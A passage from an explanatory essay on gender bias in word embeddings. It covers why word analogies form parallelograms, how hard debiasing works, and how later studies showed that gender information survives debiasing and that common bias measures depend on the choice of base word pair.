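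There are reasons to expect the male–female pairs to score above the group's average. In some of the other encyclopedic relations, many words share a partner, which should lower the score. Many things are white, for example, so shuffling the colours changes less than shuffling words like "queen" and "aunt". The ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues also have a concentration of 0.5, well above the 0.295 for inflections. This comparison slightly favours gender, because the researchers picked those ten pairs of common words as clear examples, while each BATS relation has fifty pairs. But the ten pairs also mix pronouns, names and family words. Shuffling them would produce steps such as "he" to "Mary", which involve much more than gender, so the true pairs should be more parallel than the shuffled ones. This is an inference, and a published score for the male–female pairs would be better evidence.

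How much the missing figure matters depends on how the vectors are used. A gender projection, which measures how far a word such as "nurse" leans toward the female words, requires only that female words as a group lie to one side of male words. An analogy requires a rule for pairing individual words, because "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that "queen" in particular is the counterpart of "king", and a shared direction alone can't support that claim.

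### When do four words form a parallelogram?

Pennington and colleagues, who designed GloVe around ratios of probabilities, suggested when such a rule should appear. For "king" and "queen" to differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", we need

p(w|king) / p(w|queen) ≈ p(w|man) / p(w|woman)

for every word w in the vocabulary, where p(w|king) is the probability of finding w near "king". If "beard" is four times as likely near "man" as near "woman", it must also be about four times as likely near "king" as near "queen". And if "throne" is equally likely near "man" and "woman", it must be equally likely near "king" and "queen".

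This was a conjecture until Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved it for an idealised version of skip-gram. The proof is short. During training, skip-gram keeps a second vector for each word w, its context vector, for the occasions when w appears as a neighbour of another word. Levy and Goldberg had shown that ideal training makes the dot product of a word x and the context vector of w equal to

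log [p(w|x) / p(w)] − log k

where k is the number of random words drawn at each step. Subtract the same expression for another word y, and both p(w) and k drop out:

(x − y) · (context vector of w) = log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)]

Each ratio therefore fixes how far the offset reaches along one context vector. If two pairs have the same ratios for every w, their offsets reach equally far along every context vector. These vectors span the whole space, so the two offsets must be identical. The argument also runs backwards, from identical offsets to equal ratios. (It applies to the vectors before anyone scales them to length 1.)

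The main theorem in the same paper puts the condition in terms of how often the four words occur near each other. It uses a quantity called the co-occurrence shifted pointwise mutual information, or csPMI:

csPMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] + log p(x, y)

The first term measures how much more often x and y occur together than chance predicts, and the second how often they occur together at all. Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared distance between two vectors falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises. The analogy then holds exactly if and only if three things are true:

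- csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman)
- csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman)
- the four words lie in one plane.

The first two conditions make the opposite sides of the figure equal, and the third makes it flat, so the four words form a parallelogram.

The assumptions are strong. Training must reproduce the statistics of the text without error, and every word must be equally likely to appear near itself. In skip-gram vectors that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had a magnitude of only about 0.5. Across the fourteen categories of the Google test, accuracy was higher where csPMI varied less between a category's word pairs (a correlation of −0.70).

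The family category, which contains the gender pairs, doesn't fit this pattern well. Its variance in csPMI is the fifth highest, at 2.9 compared with 0.3 for well-known capitals, but the program still got 83.6% of its questions right. The test followed the usual rule against repeating an input word, so a right answer didn't require an exact parallelogram. Fournier and Dunbar similarly warn that theories of this kind risk explaining success on the test, which depends only a little on parallel offsets. They also doubt that the four words of a real analogy lie in one plane, because the offsets are so far from parallel.

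Fournier and Dunbar tested a rival theory more directly. Allen and Hospedales had argued in 2019 that an analogy works when {king, woman} is a paraphrase of {man, queen}, meaning that the same words surround both combinations. Fournier and Dunbar trained vectors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and found that the words in only 16% of the required combinations ever appeared together within a five-word window. The vectors still solved about as many analogies as expected. For the combinations that did occur, millions of other word pairs were usually better paraphrases than the one the theory requires.

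### Words as lists of attributes

Neither the ratio condition nor the theorem explains why a text has such regular ratios. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), an early attempt to explain why analogies succeed, treats writing as a random walk through a space of topics and predicts that word vectors spread out almost evenly in all directions. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that this prediction doesn't fit the data, because a few directions account for far more of the co-occurrence statistics than others do. They instead treat each word as a list of attributes.

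In their model, each attribute has two values, such as female or male, or royal or not royal. Each attribute independently affects which words a word occurs with. The probability that two words occur together is then the product of their separate frequencies and one factor for each attribute, which depends only on the two words' values for that attribute.

The ratio condition follows because "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. When we divide p(w|king) by p(w|queen), every factor cancels except the one for gender, and the same factor remains when we divide p(w|man) by p(w|woman).

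In the smallest version of the model, with royalty and gender as the only attributes, Korchinski and colleagues can write down the vectors. Here r and g are the square roots of the strengths of royalty and gender, that is, of how much each attribute affects a word's company:

| word | royal | female | vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | no | no | (2, −2r, −2g) |
| woman | no | yes | (2, −2r, 2g) |
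| king | yes | no | (2, 2r, −2g) |
| queen | yes | yes | (2, 2r, 2g) |

The offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both (0, 0, 4g). If the embedding kept only the first two numbers, "man" and "woman" would have the same vector, and so would "king" and "queen". Analogies improve as vectors get longer partly because each additional number can represent another attribute.

The main result is that, for larger vocabularies, the parallelograms are exact if the vectors are built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence statistics, as they in effect are in word2vec and GloVe. This holds however strong or weak the attributes are. The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, so a word's vector is the sum of one contribution from each attribute. Without the logarithm, the vectors also contain directions for combinations of attributes, and the parallelograms hold only under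 narrow conditions.

Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the analogies of the Google test. Vectors built from the logarithm of the statistics did better than vectors built from the statistics themselves, and their accuracy levelled off as the vectors grew longer. They then deleted the direct evidence for each relation, which for gender meant setting the entries for "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on to zero. Accuracy barely changed, as Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos had reported in 2020. This fits the model, because the direct pairs are a tiny part of the table, and the vectors for "king" and "queen" depend on how each word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary.

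Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real words are more complicated than this. "Bank" has several senses, for example, and some attributes form hierarchies. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) extends the theory to attributes that vary continuously. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends it to hierarchies and tests this on WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Neither extension is about gender, but the first restates the condition for parallelograms, which is that the attributes behind the text must be only weakly correlated.

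A stereotype is a correlation between gender and something else. If writers mention children more often near "mother" than near "father", but crowns equally often near "queen" and "king", then the mother–father offset points in a different direction from the queen–king offset. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave this as the first of their three reasons. Stereotypes may therefore account for part of the gap between a mean cosine of 0.5 and a perfect 1. Vectors trained on text with fewer stereotypes could have more regular gender offsets.

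### Programmer and homemaker

We can now apply the ratio condition to the famous analogy. It requires

p(w|computer programmer) / p(w|homemaker) ≈ p(w|man) / p(w|woman)

for every word w. Take "software". In a heavily stereotyped newspaper, "software" might be three times as likely near "man" as near "woman". Near "computer programmer" it is surely hundreds of times as likely as near "homemaker", simply because programmers write software and homemakers, as such, don't. "Salary", "laundry" and "code" would break the condition in the same way. "King" and "queen" avoid this problem because they share most of their company, such as thrones and palaces.

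In the attribute model, the ratio for two words is the product of one factor for each attribute in which they differ. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" may well differ in gender, but they also differ in whether the work is paid, where people do it and whether it involves computers. The offset between their vectors is therefore the gender step plus a step for each of these other differences.

If an embedding were as stereotyped as this model allows, "homemaker" would differ from "computer programmer" by the entire step from "man" to "woman", plus other steps at right angles to it. The squared length of that step is 2 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.46, so "homemaker" would lean towards "woman" by 0.46 more than "computer programmer" does. As calculated earlier, it would need 0.50 to win the unconstrained query, so the answer would still be "computer programmer", even with programmers as male as men and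 homemakers as female as women.

The other steps would also make up more than half of the squared distance between the two occupations, 0.54 out of 1. In a true parallelogram they would have to be zero, and "homemaker" would have to mean a female computer programmer, just as "waitress" means a female waiter. Prejudice in a newspaper would produce that only if its writers used "homemaker" for women who program. But prejudice can produce a gender component in the vector of each occupation.

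## What gender bias remains when the analogies look clean?

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the stereotypes from the vectors. Their method, hard debiasing, produced the improvements mentioned earlier. The answer for "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician", and the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% to 6%. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a program could still recover most of the gender information from the debiased vectors.

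### How hard debiasing works

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction g, a vector of length 1 that Bolukbasi and colleagues computed from their ten gender pairs. It also requires a list of words that should keep their gender. The researchers listed 218 words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 entries in the full vocabulary. The method treats every other word as neutral.

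The first step, neutralise, removes the part of each neutral word w that lies along g, then scales the result back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The second step, equalise, treats pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Let m be the average of the two vectors and ν the part of m that doesn't lie along g:

ν = m − (m · g) g

new grandmother = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

new grandfather = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

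The two words now differ only in their position along g. Neutralising alone would not achieve this, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in other directions. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and part of that difference could remain after that step. After both steps, every neutral word is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather".

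Equalising also deletes some useful differences between words. For example, "grandfather" has a sense that "grandmother" lacks, as in grandfathering a regulation. However, the treatment barely changed results on standard tests. The score for grammatical analogies stayed at 57.0, and a score for word similarity fell from 54.5 to 54.1.

### Why the analogies come out clean

The better analogies follow from these formulas. After equalising, the offset she − he is a multiple of g, and after neutralising, no neutral word has any component along g. The gender term is therefore zero for every neutral candidate, so the program ranks these words only by their similarity to "doctor" and returns "physician". It would rank them in the same order if "he" and "she" were swapped.

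The treatment affects the pair generator even more. The offset between two neutral words now has a cosine of exactly zero with she − he, so "nurse" and "surgeon" can't appear on the list as a pair, however stereotyped the rest of their vectors are. The stereotyped pairs that remain, about nine out of 150, must each contain a word that the method exempted as gendered.

Clean analogies confirm that the program subtracted the gender direction from the word vectors, but they would look just as clean if the other 299 dimensions encoded many gender stereotypes.

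Even this success depends on sorting words correctly into gendered and neutral. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the extended list of gendered words included "wolf cub" and "Au Lait" but not "godfather". They used this list to apply hard debiasing to skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, then counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived, rather than generating new pairs. Debiasing preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, the opposite of what it should do. When they used their own rule for choosing which words to neutralise, 36.7% of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones survived.

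### What Gonen and Goldberg found

Gonen and Goldberg tested the hard-debiased Google News embedding and gender-neutral GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch in 2018. The GloVe training pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number, and pushes neutral words away from the gender direction in the remaining numbers.

For both embeddings, Gonen and Goldberg removed words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest as male or female by their gender projection before treatment. Then they checked whether the treated vectors still reflected those labels:

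- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and had a program split them into two groups by closeness alone, without seeing the labels. Random groups would match the labels about 50% of the time.
- **Neighbours.** They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this share with the word's own original lean. They did the same for professions only.
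- **Classification.** They trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 labelled words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others.

| test | Google News, original | hard-debiased | GloVe, original | gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| correlation with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| the same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
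| classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether two sets of words differ in how close they lie to two other sets. The test gives the probability that a random regrouping of the words would produce a difference at least as large. They represented gender by first names like Amy and John, because the treatments already handle words like "girl" and "brother" well.

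| association with female and male names | hard-debiased | gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| family and career | 0 | 0.000077 |
| arts and mathematics | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| arts and science | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

All six p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold, although the last one for the hard-debiased vectors is only just below it. A word like "wedding" no longer has any component along g, so its association with "Amy" must come from other dimensions.

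The clustering result also holds in Dutch. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) applied hard debiasing to three embeddings, and clustering accuracy fell by at most 0.006.

### Why "nurse" keeps its neighbours

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". These words have also lost their association with "she" but kept most of their similarity to each other. Gonen and Goldberg observe that this is almost inevitable, since debiasing barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words.

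The neutralising formula shows how little it changes. For two neutral words w and v, the new cosine is

[w · v − (w · g)(v · g)] / √[(1 − (w · g)²)(1 − (v · g)²)]

Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine with g of 0.08. For two occupations with that average cosine, the product (w · g)(v · g) is only 0.0064. Even for "homemaker" and "nurse", the two most female occupations, the earlier cosines of 0.360 and 0.333 give a product of about 0.12. If the cosine between these two words was 0.50 before the treatment, it would be about 0.43 afterwards, still far above the average of 0.13 for random words.

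### Softball and the receptionist

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that neutral words could be linked through gender, which they called indirect bias. As an example, they projected occupations onto the offset softball − football. "Receptionist", "waitress" and "homemaker" fell towards the softball end, and "businessman" and "maestro" towards the football end. Receptionists have nothing to do with softball, so a plausible explanation is that "receptionist" and "softball" both lean female.

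To measure this, they calculated the share of the similarity between two words that disappears when one removes g:

β(w, v) = (cosine before − cosine after) / cosine before

For "softball", the share was 67% with "receptionist", 38% with "homemaker" and 20% with "bookkeeper". But it was −1% with "pitcher", which is close to "softball" because softball teams have pitchers.

The 67% is a large share of a small similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". "Softball" has a cosine of 0.260 with she − he, and "receptionist" ranks between "nurse" (0.333) and "bookkeeper" (0.264). With these figures, the formula gives an original cosine of only about 0.1 between "receptionist" and "softball", no higher than for two random words.

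After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined "pitcher" at the softball end, and "receptionist" and "waitress" moved down the list. "Bookkeeper" was still fourth, as one might expect, since four fifths of its similarity to "softball" didn't come from the gender direction g. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the change promising but acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure it against.

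The 2016 paper's measure of indirect bias couldn't have detected the bias that remained, because it counts only similarity along the gender direction g, which neutralising reduces to zero for every pair of neutral words. Gonen and Goldberg credit the paper with identifying indirect bias but point out that it never measured how widespread the problem was, before or after debiasing. Their own tests do measure this, and don't depend on g once the original labels are fixed.

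### Gender or subject matter?

The words could be clustering by topic. Gonen and Goldberg's male words include "rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery", which are all common in sports reporting. The female words include "bra", "breastfeeding", "sew" and "diets". A program that groups words by similarity would probably separate sport from clothing and motherhood even if it had no information about gender. Some of the female words are also linked to women's bodies in a way that few people would call a stereotype.

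The neighbour test has the same problem. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Null It Out* that if words for science and engineering originally leaned male, "chemist" will still have many "male" neighbours after a perfect treatment, because chemists do science. Similarly, embeddings trained on text free of stereotypes would still place "nurse" near "caregiver".

One way to separate gender from subject is to change the gender in the text and keep the subject the same. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) did this with a large collection of news articles and with Wikipedia. They swapped the gendered words in a random half of the documents, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" became "the man cleaned the kitchen", and then trained new vectors on the altered text.

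Swapping gendered words alone did not break up the clusters. First names stayed the same, so an article about Tom the executive still linked executives with men. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore also swapped first names, pairing each of 2,500 male names with a female name that was about as common and about as strongly associated with one gender. With both swaps, a score for how well the clusters match gender fell by 49% on average.

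Changing a player's name from James to Mary in an article about a football injury doesn't change the article's subject. Subject matter therefore can't explain the part of the clustering that disappeared after the swaps, and gender in the text must have produced much of the clustering. The rest could come from subject matter or from gender cues that the swaps missed. A later study, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024), also suggests that names matter. In its test with professions, hiding stereotypical names worked slightly better than removing gendered words, although neither separated gender from the professions.

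This distinction matters less for the practical problem that concerns Gonen and Goldberg. They call stereotypical analogies "party tricks" and worry more about a program that learns from biased hiring decisions to prefer certain words in a résumé. Such a program could disadvantage women through words for subjects they write about more often, whether or not those words reflect a prejudice.

### A proof that debiasing works

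The same year, Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting a projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased text. This result is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's, though the two seem to conflict, because of how the proof defines "unbiased".

Skip-gram and GloVe in effect compress a large table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with each other word in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues choose a set of word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and call a word w unbiased with respect to that set if

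M(w, he) = M(w, she)

and likewise for every other pair in the set. The theorem concerns what happens when one subtracts from every other word its projection onto the space spanned by the pairs' offsets. The table that one can reconstruct from the new vectors is then unbiased in this sense.

The proof takes two steps. If training reproduces the table without error, M(w, he) is the dot product of w with the context vector of "he". If context vectors are also a fixed multiple λ of word vectors, then

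M(w, he) − M(w, she) = λ w · (he − she)

The subtraction makes w · (he − she) zero, so the two entries become equal.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 method doesn't meet these conditions. It scales all vectors to length 1 before debiasing them, which discards information needed to reconstruct the table. It then removes only one principal component, but the theorem requires removing every direction that the offsets span. Training in practice also introduces errors.

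But even a treatment that met every condition would leave "nurse" near "receptionist". The definition covers only the entries for the chosen pairs. By the same algebra, the entry for "nurse" and "receptionist" changes by λ times the dot product of the two words' removed parts, which is the small correction calculated above. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs, such as "policeman" and "policewoman", and that this may explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words.

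The theorem therefore describes a text in which "he" and "she" are equally associated with every other word, but other gender cues can remain. Hall Maudslay and colleagues produced a text close to this by swapping gendered words but not names, and the clusters persisted there too.

### Removing more than one direction

Removing one gender direction may not be enough, so Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed several from word2vec, GloVe and fastText embeddings. They computed the principal components of the offsets between the words in gender pairs and removed them one after another. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, and removing it brought the average gender projection of neutral words close to zero. Removing more components changed the WEAT score erratically, while words drifted further from their original positions and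 lost more of their old neighbours.

These directions all come from pairs that a person thought of. Ravfogel and colleagues used a program to find them instead. It trains a linear classifier, which separates words with a flat boundary, to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words. Then it removes the direction the classifier used, trains another classifier on what is left, and repeats this 35 times. After ten rounds, a new linear classifier was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% after removing the offsets of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs. Word embeddings thus contain much gender information that a list of obvious pairs misses.

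After all 35 rounds, linear classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a word's original gender. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the three WEAT associations with names were no longer significant. But a small neural network still identified the original gender of 85.0% of the words, which is possible because a network can draw curved boundaries. If all the female words lay in the middle of a space and the male words on both sides, no straight cut would separate them, but a closed curve would. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, even though it also draws curved boundaries, so one classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone.

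Other researchers have tried different kinds of subtraction. Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, predicted the vector of each neutral word from the vectors of gendered words and subtracted the prediction. *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* (2019) and *Shielded Representations* (2023) used repeated projections. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) extended the original method.

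In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) addressed curved boundaries. They searched for a projection that spreads male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words through the space in the same way, so that no classifier could tell the groups apart.

The table shows the results on tests like Gonen and Goldberg's, with the values before treatment in brackets where the studies give them. Vocabularies and scoring vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

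| method | embedding | clusters that match gender | correlation with neighbours | non-linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Feng | GloVe | 94.1% (100%) | 0.642 (0.773) | – |
| *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition* | Google News | – | – | 51.5% |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | GloVe | 0.31% (100%), on a scale where 0% is chance | 0.734 (0.852) | 85.0% |
| *Double-Hard Debias* | GloVe | 59.5% | – | – |
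| *Shielded Representations* | GloVe | – | 0.598 (0.852) | – |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | GloVe | – | – | 51.8% (100%) |

*Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) reports an even lower correlation with neighbours, 0.431. The embedding came from a single novella, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, and had only 1,312 words, so the result may not hold for a normal vocabulary.

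Some methods can bring clustering or classification close to chance, but success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. *Double-Hard Debias* nearly eliminated the clusters, yet the association of names with family and career remained significant. Strong removal also weakened the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings. It fell from 0.70 to 0.64 when Saillenfest and Lemberger kept only 125 of the 300 dimensions, and two older methods that removed gender almost as completely lowered it to 0.57 and 0.58.

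The correlation with neighbours has been the hardest to reduce, probably because it counts similarity of subject as bias. To bring it to zero, a method would have to move "chemist" away from other scientific words. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) tries to push away only the neighbours that are close to a word because of gender. "Socialite" is a difficult case because its meaning depends heavily on the neighbours that the method is supposed to push away.

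*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves that a method can remove a concept so completely that even non-linear classifiers cannot detect it, and keep everything else, provided that the concept is statistically independent of everything else. When it is not independent, some of the information one wants to keep also reveals the concept, so no method can remove the concept completely without losing some of that information. The experiments use the internal vectors of language models, but the argument applies equally to word embeddings. As long as newspapers write about nurses mostly as women, some of the information about nursing in an embedding trained on newspapers will also be information about gender.

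## Do other measures of gender bias in word vectors work better?

An analogy query adds a word's lean towards one gender to its similarity to the given word, and returns only the word with the highest total. Several other measures ignore similarity and score every word on a list chosen beforehand. They are fairly good at ranking words from more female to more male, but much less reliable for telling whether a particular word leans either way.

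### How the measures work

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed direct bias in the same paper as the homemaker example. It is an average over a set N of words that ought to be neutral, such as occupations:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here g is the gender direction, the sum runs over the words w in N, and the analyst chooses c. With c = 1, the formula gives the average absolute value of the cosines, which was 0.08 for the 327 occupations mentioned earlier. With c = 0, a word counts as 1 if it has any component along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest c = 0 for cases like college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. But real vectors nearly always have some component along g, so almost any embedding would get the worst possible score.

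This formula measures bias across a whole embedding and leaves out the direction of each word's bias. To score a single word, Zhang and colleagues use one base pair and compute w · (she − he) for vectors of length 1, which is the gender projection from the earlier sections.

WEAT comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the article that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. WEAT uses cosines in place of reaction times. For a word w, a list A of female words and a list B of male words, it computes

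s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

It then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as eight words for the arts and eight for mathematics:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

If A contains only "she" and B only "he", the word-level score for vectors of length 1 is

cos(w, she) − cos(w, he) = w · she − w · he = w · (she − he)

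When there is only one base pair, direct bias and the word-level part of WEAT are the same number, which is also the gender term in the 3CosAdd score.

The relational inner product association (RIPA), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides by the length of the offset:

RIPA = w · (she − he) / |she − he|

With several base pairs, the first principal component of their offsets replaces the single offset. RIPA uses the vectors at their original lengths, so in a perfectly trained skip-gram model a word's RIPA score is a constant times log [p(w|she) / p(w|he)], which one can compare with counts from the text. RIPA and direct bias can differ in sign only because the vectors of "she" and "he" have different lengths before scaling.

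The neighbour-based score, which Zhang and colleagues take from Gonen and Goldberg's work, looks at the 100 words nearest to w in a list of 26,145 neutral words:

score = (number of female-leaning neighbours − number of male-leaning neighbours) / 100

A score based on a word's neighbours can detect that "nurse" lies among female-leaning words even if "nurse" itself no longer leans female. However, this score also depends on a base pair, because direct bias, calculated with a base pair, determines which neighbours count as female.

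### Do the scores match anything outside the vectors?

Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral. The ranking of occupations along she − he correlated at 0.51 with these judgements and at 0.81 with the GloVe ranking mentioned earlier. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the same two embeddings using eight words for each gender and found a correlation of 0.88. Scores from two programs trained on different texts would be unlikely to correlate this well if they were mostly noise, although they could share a systematic error.

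Gender scores from word vectors can also be compared with employment figures. For 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender scores of GloVe vectors and the percentage of women among American workers. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) reports that employment explains 49.9% of the variation in the Google News scores, a correlation of about 0.71. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. The choice of occupations probably explains some of these differences. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, for example, shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped job titles that they couldn't shorten.

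Garg and colleagues also used embeddings trained on American books and magazines from each decade between 1910 and 1990. The average score of occupations moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more occupations. Within single decades, the scores matched women's employment less closely, and in the decade with the weakest match, employment explained only about 12% of the variation in scores.

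A match with employment doesn't necessarily indicate prejudice, because an accurate description of the labour market would also place "nurse" closer to "she". In an earlier version of the study, Garg and colleagues therefore tried to predict the scores from employment and from Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd judgements. Separately, the judgements explained 66% of the variation in the scores and employment explained 41%. When one regression included both, only the judgements remained significant. This suggests that the vectors follow stereotypes where stereotypes and employment differ.

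The 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, well above the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with "she" and "he" alone. Garg and colleagues averaged over longer lists of gendered words, which may have made the scores more accurate. They also left out occupations without census figures, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) compared societies by training a separate embedding on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries and 51 American regions. Women had more political power in countries where words about government leaned more female (R² = 0.28, meaning one explains 28% of the variation in the other). In American regions where words like "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned more female, women earned less relative to men (R² = 0.51). None of four sets of random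 words gave an R² above 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Friedman and colleagues' figures may still be too high, because they used a fifth of the places to pick the most predictive words in each set and then included those places in the final calculation. The figures also depend on the training method. In a comparison that used all the regions to pick the words, the figure for pay was 0.61 with skip-gram but 0.30 with GloVe. They used skip-gram, the best of the four methods they compared, for their other experiments.

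### What happens when the base pair changes?

Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions in the Google News vectors with each of the ten base pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They used kappa to measure agreement on whether the bias was male or female, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also compared professions with their plurals and capitalised forms, and checked the scores against words whose gender is known or widely assumed.

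| test | direct bias | RIPA | neighbour-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement between the ten base pairs | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| changes of base pair that move a score by at least one standard deviation | 69% | 66% | 71% |
| agreement between a word and its plural | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| agreement between a word and its form in capitals | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| agreement with the Bem inventory | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
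| agreement with the sex of animals | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

With "she" and "he" as the base pair, direct bias scores "surgeon" as male but "surgeons" as female. Only about a quarter of professions leaned toward the same gender under all ten base pairs with direct bias or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did with the neighbour-based score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the measures captures social bias reliably.

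The results on direction are less serious than they look, because many professions have projections close to zero, where a small change can reverse the direction. In the online course figures quoted earlier, "surgeon" has a projection of about −0.04, which is less than one standard deviation (0.053) from neutral. "Nurse", at about 0.29, is more than five standard deviations away. Zhang and colleagues don't separately report how often strongly leaning professions change direction.

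Kappa also makes the agreement look weaker than a correlation would. If male and female scores are about equally common, a kappa of 0.45 means that two base pairs agree on 72.5% of professions. For scores that follow a bell curve around zero, the share of agreement is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the scores from the two base pairs. An agreement of 72.5% therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65. That is too low to trust the label on a single word, but high enough to produce the correlations with employment across many words.

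The changes in the size of the scores are more worrying. Two unrelated scores drawn from the distribution for ordinary words would differ by at least one standard deviation about 48% of the time. The professions' scores differ by that much more often. Either they are more widely spread than those of ordinary words, or some base pairs move most professions in the same direction. Such a shared shift would change many male and female labels without changing the ranking.

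The Bem inventory is a psychologist's list from 1974 of traits considered desirable in men or women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". Weak agreement with it is hard to interpret, since these words may not have the same gender associations in newspapers as in the inventory. Agreement also varies greatly between base pairs. For direct bias, it was 0.45 with "mother" and "father" but 0.07 with "woman" and "man".

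The animals are a clearer test because words like "lioness" and "hen" have a known gender. Direct bias got 20 of the 26 words right when it used "she" and "he", but only 14 with "female" and "male", barely better than guessing. The neighbour-based score did worst on average, perhaps because words like "hen" and "rooster" appear in similar contexts.

Ethayarajh and colleagues presented RIPA as robust to the choice of base pair. They argued that replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would make a negligible difference, as long as the two pairs have roughly the same offset. When Zhang and colleagues tried this replacement, the measured bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 professions (28%). In practice the two offsets are not very similar, since the earlier figures for "king" and "queen" imply a cosine of only about 0.42 between the offsets.

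The choice of base pair affects bias scores more than the choice of formula. Zhang and colleagues found that RIPA and direct bias had an average agreement of 0.83 when both used the same base pair, far higher than either measure's agreement with itself when the base pair changed.

### Does a score of zero mean that a word is neutral?

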